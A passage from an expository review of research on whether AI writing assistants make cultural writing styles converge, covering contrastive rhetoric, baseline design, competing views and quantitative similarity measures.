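In every field she studied, English articles contained far more positive statements about the authors' own research. Statements about the practical use of the findings were also more common in English, but almost entirely because of psychology, sociology and education. In business and economics they were rare in both languages. An average across all fields would have shown a difference between English and Spanish writers and hidden its absence in business and economics.

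Moreno's study is also the best reply to this objection, since some national differences remained after she had matched the articles so closely. Her explanations for those differences are less secure. She attributes the scarcity of positive statements in Spanish to a stronger norm of academic modesty. Yet the Spanish authors stated their contributions more often than the English ones did, which seems inconsistent with that norm. She attributes this second result to the training that Spanish social scientists receive. Both explanations may be right, but if modesty can explain one result and training the opposite one, almost any pattern in the data could have been attributed to culture.

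Moreno also suggests that Spanish economists may have written little about practical uses because the state did not reward research for its impact. More recent funding schemes do reward impact and may already have changed these habits. If so, a government could alter a seemingly cultural pattern within a few years, even without AI.

### Fixed cultures and English norms

In 1997, Paul Kei Matsuda argued that much of this work treated writers almost as machines that reproduce the pattern of their native language, when writers actually make choices with a particular reader in mind. Half of Uysal's participants said they had considered their audience, which supports Matsuda's argument. Those who asked fewer questions in English did so because of what they thought Americans would accept, not because they had lost the habit of asking them.

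In 2004, Kubota and Al Lehner went further, arguing that contrastive rhetoric presents cultures as uniform and unchanging, and that teaching it encourages students to replace their own conventions with English ones. Their criticism is partly about values, since counting thesis statements can't settle whether a Korean student ought to adopt American conventions. It is also partly factual, because researchers have used English as the standard of comparison. If they describe English as direct and other traditions by their distance from it, they will miss whatever those traditions do that English does not. *Chinese Rhetoric and Writing* criticizes the same assumption as an "essentially monolingual and Anglo-centric view of writing".

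English norms can also enter a study through its coders and categories. Uysal, a Turkish researcher, analyzed the Turkish essays using Aristotle's three kinds of appeal and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme of claims, evidence and rebuttals. The two other coders were native English speakers who taught rhetoric at an American university. They agreed with her on at least 92% of the main claims and other parts of the argument. This agreement is high, but it only shows that the three applied the categories in the same way. If a Turkish essay contained something that fit none of the categories, all three could have missed it.

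Connor responded by moving to intercultural rhetoric. In an interview with Moreno and Suárez (2005), *From contrastive to intercultural rhetoric*, she conceded that the name "contrastive rhetoric" led researchers to look for differences, and that contrasting languages can make one seem inferior. She said that communication between cultures requires both sides to adapt, and that her center in Indianapolis was training Americans as well as foreigners.

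This answers the charge of stereotyping fairly well for research done since, but it can't improve the older evidence, which researchers collected under assumptions the field has now dropped. It also makes a simple claim about national rhetoric harder to state. Because a writer belongs to a nation, a discipline, a school and a generation, all of which change, a sentence such as "Japanese writers put the claim last" needs so many qualifications that it may apply only to one group of students in one year.

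### What a fair baseline needs

In *Tertium Comparationis*, Connor and Moreno (2005) had already proposed making these comparisons more rigorous by giving them a shared basis, which is what the title refers to. To learn whether Spaniards promote their research less than Americans do, a researcher needs articles that are alike in every other respect likely to affect promotion. Moreno and Burgess treat the shared basis as several points in common, one for each confounding factor that the researcher holds constant.

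Linguists have not agreed on a standard list of what must match for corpora to be comparable. *Can comparable corpora be compared?* quotes one that requires the same proportions, genre, subject area and period, and reports that it works well in some fields but not in others. Ebeling and Ebeling (2020) compared English and Norwegian both with translations and with separate texts in each language. A text and its translation have the same content, but translations would be a poor choice for studying argument structure. A translator normally keeps the original order, so the translation won't show how people from the translator's country would have arranged the argument themselves.

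For research on writing assistants, the objections and the better studies suggest these conditions for a valid baseline:

1. The texts are in the language the claim is about. A claim about Turkish rhetoric needs texts in Turkish. A claim about how Turks write English needs texts in English, along with a measure of the writers' fluency. Köroğlu (2024), for example, examined paragraphs in both languages by Turkish students at three levels of English.
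2. Both groups did the same task, in the same genre and field, for a similar reader. Huang Wu (2010), in *The Chinese philosophical/rhetorical tradition*, approached this by using prompts designed to produce four specific kinds of text, and collected 120 texts in English and 120 in Chinese from experienced and novice writers.
3. The texts are recent, but their writers had no AI assistance. An old newspaper column can't stand in for how people write now, and an essay from 2026 may already contain an assistant's suggestions.
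4. The researcher knows how the writers learned to write. Without this, a habit from English lessons looks the same as a habit from home.
5. The labels make sense to people from both groups. Moreno and the linguist John Swales asked authors whether the labels on their own texts matched what they had meant to do. They also divided texts by meaning instead of by sentence, so a sentence that both describes a study and praises it counts as two units.
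6. There are enough texts to show how much people within each group differ. Moreno and Swales found that 12 to 15 articles were enough to learn what the closing section of a research article usually contains. Comparing how often two groups do something generally takes more, and she recommends a pilot study to find out how many.

No study described so far meets all six. Moreno's comparison of research articles probably comes closest, but it concerns self-promotion by professional academics and reveals little about how ordinary people argue.

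### Research abstracts in nine languages

Large collections of texts can overcome the problem of small samples, and computers can now label them with little effort. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2026), in *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers*, assembled 52,487 abstracts in 14 languages and analyzed the nine languages with at least 200 abstracts each. They wanted to know when a program trained to label sentences in one language can do the same in another, so they had to measure how similarly writers in different languages arrange an abstract.

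Each sentence received one of five labels: background, objective, method, result or conclusion. The labels came from the abstracts' own section headings, which a program matched against lists of keywords, so that "Aim" and "Purpose" both became "objective". The researchers then calculated six distances between each pair of languages, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They covered how often the five roles occur, how long each section runs, how likely a role is to continue into the next sentence, where the main transitions fall, how many separate blocks each role forms, and how unpredictable the transitions are. Structural similarity is one minus the average:

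similarity(A, B) = 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅ + d₆) / 6

Abstracts in unrelated languages can be organized in similar ways. Spanish and Portuguese abstracts were very similar, as expected if related languages share a way of organizing texts, but Japanese, which is unrelated to them, scored 0.93 for similarity with both. Chinese and Russian, also unrelated, scored 0.89 because abstracts in both languages go straight to the objective. The Russian abstracts had no background sections, and only four of the 24,649 Chinese sentences were labeled as background. English scored at least 0.86 with Japanese, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Indonesian.

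The relatedness of two languages also poorly predicted how well a model could transfer from one to the other. Structural similarity predicted this slightly better, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.37 across four models. Part of that correlation reflected how well each model had learned its first language. After the researchers controlled for this, the combined measure remained significant for only two of the four models.

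These results count against the idea that each language has its own rhetoric, and they fit Taylor and Chen's emphasis on discipline. But the collection fails several of the conditions above for a baseline of cultural rhetoric. The genre matches well, since the researchers searched for abstracts with headings for methods and results. The fields match less well. Medicine and health made up 97% of the Russian abstracts and about 65% of the Spanish ones, and the researchers had no such figure for Chinese. The abstracts in each language also came from a single database. Yamauchi and Katsurai point out that this can't fully explain the differences between languages, because the Chinese, Russian, Italian and Indonesian abstracts shared a database and still differed.

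The researchers also did not match the abstracts by date. The English ones come from a dataset that appeared in 2017, before chatbots, while the team collected the others in early 2025. Some scholars may have used a writing assistant for the more recent abstracts, so a comparison with English could mix the effect of language with the effect of AI.

The labels are the most serious difficulty, because journals often decide which headings an abstract must have. The keyword method seems to have worked as intended, since a check of 50 abstracts in each of the nine languages found few mislabeled sentences. But if Chinese medical journals ask for an objective, methods, results and a conclusion, contributors will write no background section, regardless of how they were taught to write or how they argue elsewhere. Yamauchi and Katsurai think the patterns probably reflect disciplinary norms and editorial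 practices. If background sections began to spread through Chinese abstracts, the cause might be an AI assistant or new instructions to authors.

### Lost rhetoric and lost variety

Many claims about AI and culture have the form "people in Country B used to argue inductively, and now they don't." The part about the past often rests on the older literature. Suppose that in the Market Street example, a researcher reads in a 1980s study that 70% of letters in Country B open with a story. She finds that only 20% of letters written with an assistant do, and reports that AI has destroyed a storytelling tradition. If 25% of letters now written there without an assistant open with a story, the assistant accounts for only five percentage points of the drop, and schools, newspapers or a bad original sample account for the other 45.

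A researcher who finds no baseline difference in the order of claims could make the opposite mistake and conclude that there was no cultural rhetoric to lose. The Turkish and English versions of Uysal's essays had similar arguments but very different numbers of questions and figures of speech. An assistant that revises Turkish prose could remove these features without reordering the claims, and a study that measured only structure would not detect the change.

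A finding that variety fell is easier to defend. It requires comparing texts that people wrote with an assistant to texts that similar people wrote without one on the same task. If the unassisted letters give forty different reasons for closing Market Street and the assisted ones give twelve, the range of reasons has narrowed, whether or not anyone in Country B ever favored inductive order. Kubota's and Cahill's criticisms don't apply to this result, because it doesn't depend on what a culture's rhetoric used to be.

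Fluency can still distort measurements of similarity. People writing in a second language make different mistakes, and an assistant that corrects them will make their texts more alike even if their arguments don't change. Researchers can guard against this by measuring variety in claims, reasons and their order separately from variety in wording.

Experiments with their own control groups depend less on the old, disputed baselines. The results of Agarwal and colleagues, for example, don't depend on whether Kaplan or Hinds was right. But all their participants wrote in English, so the baseline for Indian participants doesn't show how Indians argue in Hindi or Tamil.

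## Four views of what writing assistants do to cultural styles

An experiment with a control group can show that an assistant made texts more alike, but people who accept that result still disagree about what it means. Some think Western norms are spreading to everyone else, while others think language models have their own pattern, which Western writers also move toward. Skeptics suspect there was little variety left to lose, because schools and journals had already standardized writing. Many applied linguists think the effect depends on how writers use the assistant, and they give more weight to the possible benefits for L2 writers, who write in a language they learned later.

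### Western norms pressed on everyone else

Agarwal and colleagues see writing assistants as part of neocolonialism, in which Western countries influence former colonies through trade, technology and culture instead of ruling them. Writers on "AI colonialism" apply this idea to technology companies that pay people in poorer countries very little to label data, and then build products around Western norms. For writing, the argument runs:

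1. Companies train assistants mostly on English text from Western sources, and judge the results by Western standards.
2. Unless a writer supplies some other cue, the assistant therefore suggests Western examples and Western manners.
3. Westerners can often use these suggestions as they are, while other people have to reject or repair them.
4. People accept many suggestions anyway.
5. So writing from other cultures moves toward Western writing, and Western writing moves much less.

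USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* summarizes an opinion piece by Yalda Daryani, a doctoral student in social psychology, and her colleagues. They call AI models' outlook "WHELM": Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male. Daryani says AI is now deciding "what sounds polite, what sounds clear, even what counts as a good answer." Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an assistant that makes an email to a boss more direct and informal, which could cause trouble in a culture where people expect to address superiors formally.

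They also warn of "cognitive imperialism", a term from earlier work on indigenous knowledge. They argue that because writing shapes thinking, constant suggestions from one culture could teach people to regard its norms as the only ones. This goes well beyond their experiment, which found that Indians' essays shifted more than Americans' but did not test how anyone thought afterwards.

Applied linguists have made similar arguments. Kuteeva and Andersson predicted in 2024 that language models would make academic writing more uniform and reproduce existing inequalities. *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026) reports that Sender Dovchin coined the term "algorithmic colonialingualism", although she also calls generative AI "a double-edged sword".

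The category "Western" in this view may be too broad, since most Westerners are not high-income, educated, liberal and male all at once. In a 2024 study of college application essays, AJ Alvero and colleagues found that AI-written essays disproportionately resembled those of affluent applicants. An assistant that writes like them could change a poor American's writing as well as an Indian's.

### A pattern of the models' own

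Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, bring together research from linguistics, psychology and computer science to argue that everyone is at risk. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. Language models favor likely continuations, so common phrases and common ways of reasoning crowd out rare ones.
2. Developers then tune the models to please human raters, which reduces variety further.
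3. Millions of people with very different lives consult the same few models.
4. People take up the wording and framing they see, often without noticing.
5. So everyone's language, perspectives and reasoning drift toward what the models produce.

The third premise extends the argument beyond dull prose. Even a small, isolated community develops variety because its members have different experiences, but a shared global system may supply a phrase or an idea before that variety can appear. Sourati and colleagues compare this to "McDonaldization", the sociologist George Ritzer's term for how the pursuit of efficiency and predictability removes local differences.

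Sourati and colleagues extend the worry to reasoning. Menominee children in the United States often group animals by ecological relationships, such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tend to group them by biological category, and neither approach is a mistake. Language models often work through problems in a chain of explicit written steps, and the researchers fear that users will come to treat this format as the correct way to reason. They present this as an emerging concern, and it is the least supported part of their case.

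They also say that the models' pattern is not culturally neutral, since it leans toward the norms of affluent English speakers in the Global North. They agree with Agarwal and colleagues on this point, and Dehghani supervised Daryani's piece too. The two views differ in what they imply for Americans, whose writing should hardly change if the models simply write like them. There is some reason to doubt that the models write like Americans, because *Rethinking AI in Writing Pedagogy* describes ChatGPT's essays as polished in structure but weak in authorial presence, traits that are hardly specific to one country.

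### Standardization before AI

The skeptical case combines critics of contrastive rhetoric with linguists who regard AI as the latest of many pressures on writers, and few people hold all of it:

1. Researchers never properly showed that nations have stable rhetorics.
2. Schools, tests and journals spent decades training people to write in a few accepted forms.
3. Assistants learned from the resulting texts, so they mostly suggest forms that writers already knew.
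4. So assistants add little to a process that was well under way, and they are not destroying ancient traditions.

Hyland (2026), in *Writing in the AI era*, supports the second premise. He argues that AI has "sharpened, rather than created" the tensions in teaching L2 writing, and recalls that word processors, spellcheckers and machine translation also caused unease before teachers absorbed them. He thinks a tool that can write the whole essay raises harder questions, however. Journals also put pressure on writers. The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Language Barrier to AI Bias* (2025) criticizes editors who reject manuscripts for their English before considering the ideas. The Common Reader's *Who Speaks Here?* traces the worry about ready-made prose to George Orwell, who complained in 1946 of bad habits that "spread by imitation". Even Sourati and colleagues accept that global communication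 was reducing linguistic variety before language models arrived.

However, many of the older pressures worked country by country. Turkish teachers encouraged rhetorical questions, for example, while American teachers wanted an explicit thesis. A national curriculum makes people within a country write more alike but can keep countries different. An assistant used in both countries pushes their writers toward the same style. International journals did this earlier, but only for the few people who write for them, whereas assistants also help with private email. So even if the first two premises are right, assistants could still have a large effect on the differences between countries.

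### Access to the forms that readers reward

In applied linguistics, much of the debate about access followed Warschauer, Tseng and colleagues (2023), in *The affordances and contradictions of AI-generated text for writers of english*. With later work, it gives this argument:

1. Examiners, editors and employers penalize L2 writers who lack the expected forms, whatever the quality of their ideas.
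2. Richer writers have always been able to pay for help with those forms.
3. Assistants offer similar help to far more people.
4. What an assistant does to a text depends on what the writer asks for and how well they judge the result.
5. So some convergence is a gain for L2 writers, and they can avoid much of the rest.

Pecorari's reply to Warschauer and colleagues, *Generative AI* (2023), discusses their example of a student who is surprised to be criticized for using AI when wealthier classmates hire tutors to edit their work. Hyland adds that students whose first languages use another script, such as Arabic or Thai, have to learn academic conventions and an unfamiliar writing system at the same time. If an assistant handles the sentences, these students can give more attention to the argument.

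Jacob, Tata and Warschauer (2023), in *Emergent AI-assisted discourse*, followed a Chinese doctoral student in California, whom they call Kailing, as she used ChatGPT to plan, draft and revise a research proposal. ChatGPT's first ideas were too generic to use. After she talked to colleagues, read the literature and asked narrower questions, it described a keyboard that helps autistic children communicate, which she included in her proposal. She also knew that it invented citations. The researchers concluded that she kept her own voice. But they chose her because she was the most proficient user they had met, so her case is little evidence of what usually happens, though it shows that a writer can keep her voice while using ChatGPT.

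Warschauer and colleagues themselves identified a problem here, which they called the "with or without contradiction". Pecorari explains that people who already write well make better use of AI. Those who need the most help may therefore be the least able to notice when a suggestion changes their argument. Hyland likewise expects inexperienced writers to rely on AI instead of rhetorical judgment.

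Jacob and colleagues also cite a study of consultants in which AI improved the work of below-average performers by 43% and that of above-average performers by 17%. The study did not examine L2 writers, but it suggests that an assistant can narrow gaps in quality. Narrowing a gap is a kind of convergence, so supporters of access should expect L2 writing to become more like L1 writing in some ways, and many would welcome it.

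Liu and Zhu (2026) describe a drawback they call "pragmatic flattening" in *The Cost of Perfect English*. When AI polishes Chinese students' essays, it can remove culturally preferred ways of being polite and taking a stance, along with the errors. Hyland describes a tension between access and conformity, and thinks the outcome will depend more on teaching than on the technology. *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing*, by five sociolinguists, similarly concludes that AI could reinforce language hierarchies or help people resist them, depending on its design, governance and use.

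### From training text to suggestions

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. If most people who wrote about their favorite food in its training text were American, "pizza" becomes a more likely continuation than "biryani". Before their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues tried adding "Give American suggestions" to the assistant's instructions. The model gave Western suggestions with or without this line, but switched to Indian ones when the user's text supplied Indian context, so it had evidently learned about Indian life.

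This default toward Western subjects is well established, at least for models of that period. Skewed training text may also produce a default order of argument, but this is conjecture, since stating the claim first could instead come from later tuning or from the request for an "essay".

A skew in the training text does not by itself make a model's output uniform. If 60% of the letters about Market Street in the training text open with a claim and 40% with a story, a model that chose openings in the same proportions would still open 40% of its letters with a story. A model that always chose the most likely opening would never open with one. Sourati and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to next-token prediction itself, but a model that predicts well has to get the proportions right. Much of the loss probably comes from how developers tune the model and how the system chooses among possible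 continuations. Sourati and colleagues report that making this choice more random is not enough to restore the lost variety, which points toward tuning.

To tune a model on human preferences, developers have raters compare pairs of answers. They train a second model to predict which answer raters will choose, then adjust the first model to produce answers that score well. If 55 out of 100 raters prefer the blunt Market Street letter to the bread-shop one, the scoring model learns to score blunt letters higher. Tuning can then lead the assistant to write blunt letters nearly every time, even though only a slim majority of raters preferred them. Developers usually limit how far tuning can move a model, which reduces this effect.

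Sourati and colleagues cite experiments in which such tuning reduced variety in style and expression, so this effect is established. USC Dornsife adds that companies hire raters from many countries but train them to apply standardized Western criteria. If so, hiring raters from more countries would not help much. The claim that these criteria favor a particular argument structure is still conjecture.

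### From suggestions to whole populations

An inline suggestion acts as a default because accepting it is easier than thinking of something else and typing it. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, Indian participants accepted an average of 25% of the suggestions in a task, and Americans accepted 19%. Yet no Indian participant ended up writing about the first celebrity the assistant suggested, who was nearly always Western. People seem to resist a default when they already know what they want to say. Fewer people decide in advance how to move from one sentence to the next, so defaults may influence structure and style more than subject. People are known to accept many defaults, but whether they keep the habits after turning the assistant off is conjecture.

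Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, worked out mathematically what happens when many people repeatedly consult one model. They represent a style as a set of proportions, such as how often someone uses each of several constructions. Writer i has a preferred style rᵢ, the model has a style q, and λ is the pressure to conform to the model, from 0 to 1. If the model stays the same, the writer's style eventually settles at:

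pᵢ = (1 − λ) rᵢ + λq

Suppose a writer in Country A prefers to open 80% of letters with the claim, a writer in Country B prefers to open 30% that way, and the assistant opens 90% that way. If λ is 0.5, the writers end up at 85% and 60%, and the gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 25. If λ is 1, both end up at 90%. People within each country also become more alike, because the same formula applies to them.

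Suppose instead that the assistant writes exactly like Country A, with 80% of its letters opening with the claim. With λ at 0.5, the writer in Country A stays at 80%, the one in Country B moves to 55%, and the gap is again 25 points. Because the gap is the same in both cases, only the change in Country A distinguishes a pull toward Western style from a pull toward the models' own pattern.

The framework helps explain why it matters what an assistant is used for. λ would presumably be high for a scientist whose journal rejects unfamiliar English and low for someone writing to a sister. Thejaswi and colleagues show that differences survive if people keep some weight on their own preferences, and that personalized models can also preserve them. They also show that people may conform more than is good for everyone, because each writer gains clarity but ignores the value of their distinctiveness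 to others. An assistant could therefore benefit every L2 writer who uses it while reducing valuable variety across the population. These results describe an idealized population, illustrated with simulations, and the size of λ for real writers is still unknown.

The last mechanism is a feedback loop. People publish text they wrote with an assistant, developers collect it to train the next model, and that model's suggestions influence what people write next. Agarwal et al. and Sourati et al. both warn that each turn of this loop could make writing more uniform.

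In Thejaswi and colleagues' model, though, retraining moves the shared norm without bringing writers closer together, as long as everyone feels the same pressure to conform. If the two countries in the example supply equal amounts of text, the assistant moves from 90% to 55%, the average of the writers' preferences. The writers settle at 67.5% and 42.5%, still 25 points apart. If Country A supplies nine-tenths of the text, the assistant settles at 75% and the writers at 77.5% and 52.5%. Retraining on people's writing could weaken a pattern peculiar to the models while giving the countries that publish most the greatest influence over the norm.

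This result depends on people's preferences never changing, which is doubtful for children who learn to write from assisted text. It also depends on each new model learning the average accurately. Experiments have established that models trained on text from other models can lose variety, but the idea of a loop that keeps narrowing human writing is still conjecture.

### What each view predicts

The skeptical view predicts that differences between cultures were small at baseline and that styles were already becoming more similar before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The access view predicts that writing will change less when people ask for corrections than when they ask for drafts, so the differences among users matter more than the average over all of them. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models altered students' meaning when asked only to fix grammar, which is an early sign that this prediction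 may be wrong.

| View | Within-group similarity | Between-group similarity | Direction of movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants press Western norms on everyone else | Rises, mainly among non-Western writers | Rises by more than a general increase in similarity would explain | Non-Western writers move toward unassisted Western writing; Westerners hardly move |
| Models have a pattern of their own | Rises in every group | Rises as all groups approach the same pattern | Everyone, including Westerners, moves toward text that models write alone |
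| Writing was already standardized | Already high in school and professional genres; assistants add little | Already rising before 2022; assistants add little | Continues toward the forms that schools, tests and journals reward |
| The effect depends on use | Rises with heavy or uncritical use; changes little when skilled writers direct the assistant | Rises mainly where readers penalize L2 writers, such as in English-language journals | L2 writers move toward the norms of the genre, and less in personal writing |

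## How convergence can be measured, and what each measure misses

The four views predict different changes in how similar texts are and in which direction the texts move. To test those predictions, researchers need a numerical measure of similarity, and every such measure leaves something out. The two Market Street letters are a good test case because a measure of argument structure should tell them apart.

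### Similarity of embeddings

Researchers usually score the similarity of two embeddings, u and v, by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity compares two essays, each represented as a list of numbers. It is calculated by multiplying the lists number by number, adding up the results, and dividing the sum by the product of the lists' magnitudes. The score is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Agarwal and colleagues scored every pair of essays on the same topic and averaged the scores, first within each country and then across the two.

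Comparing text embeddings works even when two texts share no exact phrases, and it can detect a similarity that nobody thought to look for. But the similarity score can't show what the texts have in common. It could rise because an assistant gave everyone the same examples, phrases or order of argument. Of these, the order of argument probably affects an embedding least.

A rise in similarity between two countries may also be part of a general rise. One simple correction subtracts the similarity between the countries from the average similarity inside them:

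G = ½ [S(A, A) + S(B, B)] − S(A, B)

When every embedding has length 1, G is on average half the squared distance between the two countries' average embeddings. Suppose similarity without an assistant is 0.50 inside each country and 0.45 between them, so G is 0.05. With an assistant, the scores are 0.60 and 0.55. Similarity between the countries has risen by 0.10, but so has similarity inside each, so G is still 0.05 and the countries are as distinct as before. If the score between them had reached 0.58, G would have fallen to 0.02. Agarwal and colleagues made a looser check of this kind by comparing the rise in similarity between countries with the rise inside each.

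Embeddings can also show how a text moves between two versions. Movement in a common direction does not guarantee homogenization, although Abdulhai and colleagues interpret the common direction of AI revisions on their map that way. If every essay moved the same distance in the same direction, the essays would remain exactly as far apart as they began.

Their map also uses a standard technique to reduce a long list of numbers to the two dimensions along which the points vary most. If AI revisions differ a lot from drafts, that difference will probably become one of the two dimensions, and the map will show it as prominently as possible.

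### Guessing the writer's country

Another approach is to train a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to guess which country a writer comes from. If an assistant erases differences between countries, the guesses should get worse. Agarwal and colleagues trained one classifier on essays written with the assistant and another on essays written without it. For each classifier, they split the essays into 20 parts and tested it on each part in turn after training it on the other 19. Of the 65 people who had the assistant, 36 were Indian, so accuracy on their essays should be compared with the roughly 55% that a program would score by always answering "Indian".

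A classifier can pick up any consistent difference, however trivial. If everyone in Country B writes "centre" and everyone in Country A writes "center", it could identify the writer's country every time, even if the letters argue identically. Its accuracy could also fall just because Indian writers stopped naming Indian dishes.

Agarwal and colleagues tried to rule this out by training on random subsets of the embedding, some with only 12 of its 3,072 numbers. Accuracy was still lower with the assistant, but this is weak evidence because information about a text's subject is spread across the whole embedding, and even a random dozen numbers will carry some of it. Their test on emails asking a boss for leave is more convincing, because people had little reason to mention food or festivals in them. They also ran a grammar checker on the essays and found that the assistant reduced errors by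 similar amounts in both countries, so corrected grammar is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Researchers also have to decide whether to retrain the classifier for each set of texts. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* trained its classifier on research abstracts from 1999 to 2021 and tested it on papers from three periods, the last of which began in 2023. Lower accuracy in the last period might mean that traces of the first language had faded, or that they had taken forms absent from the older abstracts. The researchers reply that accuracy had already fallen for papers from 2016 to 2022, which overlap with the training years. That overlap makes new forms a less likely explanation for the earlier fall, but it doesn't rule them out for the later one.

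### Counting words and phrases

Counts of metadiscourse are the simplest measure of rhetorical style:

rate = 1,000 × (number of markers) / (number of words)

Such a count shows exactly what changed, and anyone can check it, even if they disagree with the choice of features. Choosing the features is difficult. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, examines the claim that AI makes academic writing less formal. Scholars don't agree on what informality consists of, so the researchers counted specific features, including self-mention and passive voice.

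Word counts don't show how a word is used. "Perhaps we should close the street" softens a proposal, while "Perhaps you have never carried shopping in the rain" mocks the reader. Word lists also transfer badly between languages. Spanish and Turkish writers can express "I" through a verb ending, so counting pronouns would make them look less personal than English writers. Word counts also miss changes in the order of an argument, because they stay the same when a claim moves from the last line to the first.

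To compare several features at once, a researcher can treat a style as a set of proportions, as Thejaswi and colleagues do. They measure the diversity of a population by the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of writers. For two writers with proportions p and q, and x halfway between them:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖x) + ½ KL(q‖x), where KL(p‖x) = Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ / xₖ)

The divergence is 0 when the proportions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. In the invented baseline for Market Street, 80% of letters in Country A and 30% in Country B opened with a claim, and the rest opened with a story, which gives a divergence of 0.19. When the shares moved to 60% and 50%, the divergence fell to 0.007. The gap between the countries shrank by 80%, from 50 percentage points to 10, while the divergence shrank by 96%. Because the two measures give different figures for the same change, readers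 need to know which one a study reports.

### Labeling paragraphs

Kim and colleagues measured order directly, using the roles that their LLM judge gave each paragraph, such as thesis, support or reframing. They divided each essay into eight equal stretches and recorded which roles appeared in each, which would show whether theses tend to come early. They also calculated how often one role leads to another:

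P(b | a) = (times b directly follows a) / (times anything directly follows a)

An essay might have four paragraphs in this order: support, support, thesis, proposal. Support is followed once by more support and once by the thesis, so each of those transitions gets a probability of one half.

This measure comes closest to what Kaplan and Hinds were writing about. However, a transition covers only neighboring paragraphs, so it would not reveal that an essay returned at the end to the story it began with. The labels also don't record order inside a paragraph. If each Market Street letter is a single paragraph, both get the labels "thesis" and "support", and there are no transitions to count. For texts that short, researchers have to label sentences, as Yamauchi and Katsurai did with abstracts.

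The list of roles is based on a particular view of what an argument is. In Maynard's copying text, the passage about cars could count as reframing, as support or as having no role. Each choice gives the text a different structure, and a Japanese reader might not accept any of these structures.

### The unique rate of arguments

Kim and colleagues also measured how many different arguments a group makes. Their judge extracted the main argument from each essay, then compared arguments within the same debate in pairs and labeled each pair equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. Equivalent and strongly overlapping pairs count as matches. The unique rate is the share of arguments that match no other argument in the group.

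In a larger group every argument has more chances to find a match, so the rate falls as the group grows. To make groups comparable, Kim and colleagues calculated the rate that they would expect in samples of the same size, m:

Uₘ = (1/n) Σ C(n − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

Here n is the number of arguments in the group, dᵢ is how many others match argument i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each term in the sum is the chance that a sample containing argument i contains none of its matches.

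Suppose five people give these reasons for closing Market Street:

- The shops would sell more.
- More customers would come.
- The air would be cleaner.
- Children would be safer.
- The town would get back the market square it used to have.

The first two overlap, so each has one match, and the other three have none. In samples of three, each argument appears alongside two of the other four, and there are six ways to choose those two. For the argument about sales, three of the six leave out its match, so its term is 0.5. The same is true of the argument about customers, and the other three terms are 1:

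U₃ = (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.8

In the full set of five, the two overlapping arguments always meet, so their terms are 0:

U₅ = (0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.6

Measured repetition can rise just because a sample is larger. A study that compared 5 human essays with 50 AI essays without adjusting for sample size could find the AI essays more repetitive even if both sets came from the same pool of ideas.

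The unique rate also depends heavily on what counts as a match. For supporting arguments in human essays, Kim and colleagues found a unique rate of 41% when strong overlap counted as a match and 94.9% when only equivalent arguments did. AI essays had lower rates under both rules, so the comparison between human and AI essays holds, but unique rates can't be compared across studies that define a match differently.

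Two countries can have high unique rates even if people in them make the same arguments. If ten people in one country each make a different argument, and ten people in the other make those same ten arguments, one each, both countries score 1. To compare groups, Kim and colleagues calculated the share of each group's arguments that match an argument in the other group, then averaged the two shares. Neither the unique rate nor this average depends on the order in which an essay presents its arguments.

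### The questions that texts answer

In *QUDSIM*, Namuduri, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure structure without measuring subject matter. They used a linguistic theory that treats a text as a series of answers to unspoken questions, called questions under discussion. Obituaries of a physicist and a singer have few words in common, but both may answer "What were this person's greatest accomplishments?" and then "What legacy did they leave?"

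A language model first cuts each text into segments on single topics, strips out names and details, and writes one or two general questions that each segment answers. It then looks for sentences in the other text that answer the same questions. The score from segment S to segment T in the other text is an average over the questions that S produced:

sim(S → T) = average of (answering sentences inside T) / (all answering sentences in the other text)

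Suppose there are two questions from S. Four sentences in the other text answer the first question, and three of them are in T. Two sentences answer the second, and one of them is in T. The score is the average of the two fractions, (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.625. If the score in the other direction is 0.4, QUDsim takes the harmonic mean, 2 × 0.625 × 0.4 / (0.625 + 0.4), which is about 0.49. The harmonic mean is low unless both scores are high. Two segments align when the score passes a threshold in both directions.

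If each point in the Market Street letters is a segment, the blunt letter has four: the proposal, the shoppers, the children and the deliveries. The bread-shop letter has five: the burst pipe, the shoppers, the children, the deliveries and the proposal. All four segments of the blunt letter would probably align with four of the five in the bread-shop letter, giving aligned shares of 1 and 0.8. Namuduri and colleagues score whole texts by the harmonic mean of these shares, which is 0.89 here. The letters would therefore count as very similar under QUDsim, though the blunt letter is deductive and the bread-shop letter is inductive.

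Order counts only when the researchers look for templates, which are runs of consecutive segments that align with consecutive segments in the other text. The letters share a run of three (shoppers, children, deliveries), which doesn't include the proposal. The positions of the aligned segments show that the proposal comes first in one letter and last in the other, but the summary score leaves this out.

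Namuduri and colleagues compared QUDsim's alignments with those of linguistics students. QUDsim scored higher than cosine similarity (0.38 against 0.29, where 1 is a perfect match), but about six in ten of its alignments did not match the students'.

There were also only ten human texts, and they averaged 1,216 words, compared with 455 for the AI texts. A longer text has more segments that can go unmatched, so length may account for some of the difference between human and AI writing. The tests used obituaries, stories and blog posts, so nobody yet knows how well the method works on opinion essays.

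### Spread and direction

Inoshita and colleagues had an LLM judge score essays from 1 to 5 on features such as argument depth and cohesion, then compared how widely the scores varied before and after AI revision. Two of their measures contain the same information:

variance ratio = (variance of human essays) / (variance of assisted essays)

homogenization index = 1 − (variance of assisted essays) / (variance of human essays)

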